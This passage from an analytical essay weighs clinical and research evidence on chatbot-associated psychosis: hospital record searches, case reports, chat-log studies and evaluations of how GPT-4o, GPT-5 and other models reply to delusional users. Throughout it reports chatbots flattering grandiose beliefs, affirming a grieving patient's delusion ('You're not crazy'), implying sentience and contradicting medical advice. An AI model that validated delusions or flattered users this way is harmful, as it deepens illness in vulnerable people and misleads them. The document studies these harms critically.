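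In one message, the writer said a "cosmic council" had appointed him to guide humanity and asked what his priorities should be. ChatGPT's reply, which Gratzer quotes in *From the Editor*, called this "an incredible—and profound—calling" and listed priorities, starting with unity and empathy. Grandiose messages like this one drew worse replies than delusional ones. That fits the press cases, in which Torres, Brooks and Irwin all came to believe they had an extraordinary role or had made an extraordinary discovery.

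When the researchers analysed each version separately, the odds of a worse rating were 9 times higher for psychotic messages than for ordinary ones with GPT-5, 14 times higher with GPT-4o and 43 times higher with the free version. News reports give different numbers because a joint analysis of all three versions put the free version's figure at 26. These figures compare odds, not probabilities, so the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, overstates the difference. If 5 percent of ordinary messages got a poor reply, odds 26 times higher would mean about 58 percent of psychotic ones did, a rate nearly 12 times as high.

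Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. With only 79 psychotic messages, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. More importantly, the team ran its tests on 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before the October update, so the results cannot show whether the update worked. They do support OpenAI's own low score for the August model.

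Jutla thought long conversations might produce even worse replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examines such conversations, using chat logs provided by 18 people who had been through delusional episodes with chatbots. The researchers took 589 excerpts of about 20 messages, showed newer models each excerpt up to a given user message, and had each model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

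GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours in 50.3 percent of the replies scored for them, compared with 15.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4. This is the best independent evidence that OpenAI's models have improved, though it cannot isolate the effect of the October update. The measured gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had behaved badly. The AI judge matched human ratings only 78 percent of the time, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

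The same comparison tests Sakata's claim that word-by-word prediction "locks in" a belief well. Both models predict one word at a time and were given the same delusional conversation, yet one went along with it three times as often. Prediction makes a reply depend on the conversation so far, but training strongly affects whether the reply agrees. Sakata was right that the earlier conversation influences the reply. Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points.

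Other companies' models varied widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1 percent on delusional behaviours, worse than GPT-4o. Anthropic had described the same method of replaying old conversations, called prefilling, in a December 2025 post on protecting users' wellbeing, but its models' results in DelusionEval were still uneven. Relational behaviours, such as expressing romantic affinity with the user, appeared in 13.6 percent of replies from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0 percent from the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

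### Retirement, new safeguards and lawsuits

GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, but did not mention delusions. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that outside developers could keep using the model in their own products.

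In May OpenAI introduced a safeguard that lets ChatGPT keep short, temporary "safety summaries" of worrying earlier conversations and take them into account in later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the summaries only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and names biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. It doesn't mention delusions, although the summaries seem well suited to delusions that build up over weeks. The October 2025 training does address delusions, and OpenAI said then that it would test future models for psychosis and mania before release.

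The company also faces legal and political pressure. Moore and colleagues note that private lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, and that 42 US states have demanded protection from sycophantic and "delusional outputs". They also count five US congressional hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots' risks to mental health.

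## Does later clinical evidence bear out his account?

Sakata's twelve cases did not establish how often people become psychotic during heavy chatbot use or how much the chatbot contributes. Researchers have since searched hospital records, described individual patients and read the chat logs of people who had delusions. Their findings fit his more cautious claim, that chatbots worsen psychosis in vulnerable people, better than his remark that everyone is vulnerable. None of these studies can show what would have happened without the chatbot.

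### How often it happens

The largest search took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started from 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They extracted notes containing AI-related keywords and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and removed chance matches, leaving 73 patients. Seventeen had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no recorded chatbot use. The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis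 in the remaining 28 and classified these cases as AI psychosis.

That is 0.013 percent of the patients, or about one in 7,700. But the 215,712 patients include everyone treated for any mental health problem, so the share among people with psychosis must be higher. If one in twenty of the patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), that share would be about one in 385.

The count is also probably too low. The search could find a case only if someone mentioned the chatbot, the clinician recorded it, and the note contained one of the keywords. Some of the 28 patients with delusions about AI may have been heavy users whose doctors never asked about it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That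 is a quarter of what the search found across the whole medical centre in more than three years, which suggests that clinicians who look for such cases find more.

Østergaard's group had already run a similar search in Denmark, covering September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 of them. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, or about one in 4,900 of all the patients whose records were searched. The others included people with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness.

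The Danish and American rates are fairly close, but both depend on what clinicians wrote down, so they are weak evidence of the true rate. Østergaard called his cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thought the rise in such notes came partly from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

Sakata's caseload looks unusual next to these figures. After GPT-4o's release, the Vanderbilt search found about one case a month across the medical centre, while Sakata alone counted twelve hospitalizations in a little over seven months. He may have seen more because he was asking about AI, or because San Francisco has more heavy users. But Joseph Pierre, a psychiatry professor also at UCSF, had seen only a handful of cases when the university interviewed him.

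John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, had seen even less. In Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he says that the news stories led him to expect a wave of patients, which never came. This is a good reason to doubt the headline of Harrison Dupré's article on Sakata's thread, which called it a "wave", but a weaker reason to doubt the cases themselves, because at one recorded case a month in a large medical centre, most psychiatrists would go a long time without seeing one. Torous adds that people are not coming to hospital saying that AI caused their illness, but someone who believes a delusion would hardly describe it that way.

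OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 490,000 people out of 700 million. Bergson and colleagues write that their own Vanderbilt figure "converges" with this one, but the two measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure counts patients over more than three years whose notes link their psychosis to a chatbot. OpenAI's counts users in a single week who seem psychotic or manic for any reason. It includes a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years if he tells ChatGPT about his delusions, even if ChatGPT responds well and does him no harm. If three in every thousand users have a psychotic illness, and a quarter of them mention a symptom in a given week, they alone would make up 0.075 percent of users.

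OpenAI's count may also include false alarms. Suppose that 200 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 180 of them, but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of everyone else, would flag about 680 people. That is close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent, yet nearly three-quarters of those flags would be mistakes. A detector could also miss people whose delusions sound like physics or mathematics. So the 0.07 percent is not a rate of harm, and even as a count of symptoms it could be too high or too low.

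### What the chatbot contributes

Torous, who directs the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, wants doctors to ask what part the chatbot played instead of whether a case is "AI psychosis". In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, he described four roles a chatbot might play, writing with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and with Spencer Roux, who contributed the patient's perspective. Bergson and colleagues sorted 27 of their 28 cases into these roles, and the remaining case fitted none of them.

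| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms the person already has | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user | 0 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |

The 18 amplifier cases, 64 percent of the total, are what Sakata's account would predict. But the study did not test whether the chatbots made anyone worse. The raters put patients in this group because the notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis, and the raters could not check whether those notes were right.

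The small number of catalyst cases is also less informative than it looks, because only a previously healthy person can be one. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so few could have qualified. Yet 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. Only 11 were not, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases must have been first episodes. These patients may have had depression, anxiety or early signs of psychosis for years without becoming fully psychotic. In such a patient, a chatbot might be the "trigger" that Sakata described, or it might be worsening an episode that had already begun.

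First episodes were much rarer in the comparison groups, at 3 of the 17 patients who used AI harmlessly and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about their strange new experiences, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that supplies some. The difference may also reflect what doctors record. In a first episode, a doctor takes a long history and looks for recent changes, so they are likely to note heavy chatbot use, while a doctor who has treated someone's schizophrenia for a decade has less reason to.

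Sheffield's explanation also fits Karthik Sarma's suggestion that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in a first episode often type questions related to their delusions into search engines early on, and some may now ask chatbots instead. The answers would still matter, because a chatbot can tell the user that the delusion is true.

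Torous makes the clearest sceptical case. He imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. Some of Vanderbilt's six object cases may be like this. If so, they would not support Sakata's claim that chatbots make psychosis worse.

Bergson and colleagues also report that clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. This is only weak evidence that sycophancy was to blame. The months after the release make up about 57 percent of the study period, so an even spread would put 16 cases in them. The excess is probably not due to chance, but chatbot use was growing throughout. If patients did six-sevenths of their chatting after the release, one would expect 24 cases even if chatbots had become no more harmful. News coverage in 2025 probably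 also made clinicians more likely to mention chatbots in their notes. Clinicians named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. The timing was more prominent in the summary of an earlier preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. In the published version, the researchers state that their design cannot establish causation.

### What the chat logs show

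The raters classified none of the Vanderbilt cases as co-authorship, although the transcripts in the press support that role most strongly. This is probably because the raters were reading doctors' notes. A doctor may write that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusions, but will rarely record whether the patient or the chatbot came up with each part of the story, which someone would have to read the conversation to find out.

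Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) were able to do this for a patient at UCSF in *You're Not Crazy*. Sakata was not a co-author. The patient, called Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, took a prescription stimulant, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. She started using GPT-4o while on call and badly short of sleep. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

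At first ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But she kept pressing it and told it to use "magical realism energy". It then said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could talk to her brother. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

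This case supports several parts of Sakata's account. Ms. A had risk factors, her symptoms escalated within days, and the chatbot encouraged a belief she had brought to it. Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had played a "facilitating or mediating role", unlike the television or radio in older delusions, the same contrast Sakata drew. They could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the stimulant or the lost sleep. The case also shows that understanding the technology is not enough protection, because Ms. A had worked with language models and knew how they functioned.

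Her relapse three months later fits his account less well. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she was again spending long periods with ChatGPT, though it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". After sleeping poorly during air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Pierre and colleagues say that these delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which suggests that its role may be more coincidental than causal.

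In a second case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose manic episode they attribute to drugs. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he was getting. Even if it played no part in starting his illness, it could have made him harder to treat.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of conversations, totalling 391,562 messages, from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They labelled the messages with an AI model, which agreed with the majority of human reviewers 78 percent of the time on a sample checked by hand. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' broad definition, which includes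 summarizing what the user has just said, as a good therapist also does. A more telling result is that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages.

The logs also help test Sakata's image of a "hallucinatory mirror". When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, which fits that image. But it was also 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Although a user in love with a chatbot may well hope to hear this, it is a new claim, so Sakata's comparison with folie à deux describes the exchange better.

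These results don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Moore and colleagues recruited people who believed they had been harmed, many of them through a support group and some through journalists, and then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. 81 percent of the conversations involved GPT-4o. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who had talked to it just as much and stayed well, so the logs can show that chatbots encouraged these delusions, but not whether the same encouragement would make most people delusional.

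To try to fill this gap, Sarma and his colleagues at UCSF are inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs, which the team will compare with what it knows about the patients' mental health. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, though nobody knows for sure. If Sarma is right, Sakata went too far in saying that everyone is vulnerable, unless he meant only that anyone can become vulnerable by going without sleep or taking drugs.

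### Is "AI psychosis" the right name?

Many clinicians take the problem seriously but dislike the label. In early 2026 the Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members about AI psychosis and received 97 responses. According to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, 62 percent of those who answered the question called the term misleading but the phenomenon concerning. About 9 percent thought the concern was overblown. The respondents chose to join the society and to answer the survey, so they may not represent psychiatrists in general.

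Some clinicians object that the label "AI psychosis" implies AI is the cause, and also point out that many of the people concerned have delusions but few other signs of psychosis. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI-associated delusions" instead. According to a summary by the blogger valethrum in *We Build Around It*, they reasoned in a related article that the known cases often had manic overtones but rarely involved hallucinations or disorganized thinking.

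That description fits Allan Brooks and his mathematics better than it fits the hospital patients. Ms. A was disorganized and agitated when she reached hospital. At Vanderbilt, seven of the 28 patients had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, but none had a primary diagnosis of delusional disorder, the illness in which delusions are the main symptom. The difference is partly due to selection, since Bergson and colleagues included only people with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, whereas reporters and support groups hear from anyone who feels harmed. The doctors and the reporters may therefore be describing two overlapping groups, people whose serious mental illness was made worse by a chatbot and people who were persuaded by a chatbot of something false. Sakata's twelve patients, all hospitalized with severe symptoms, belong to the first group.
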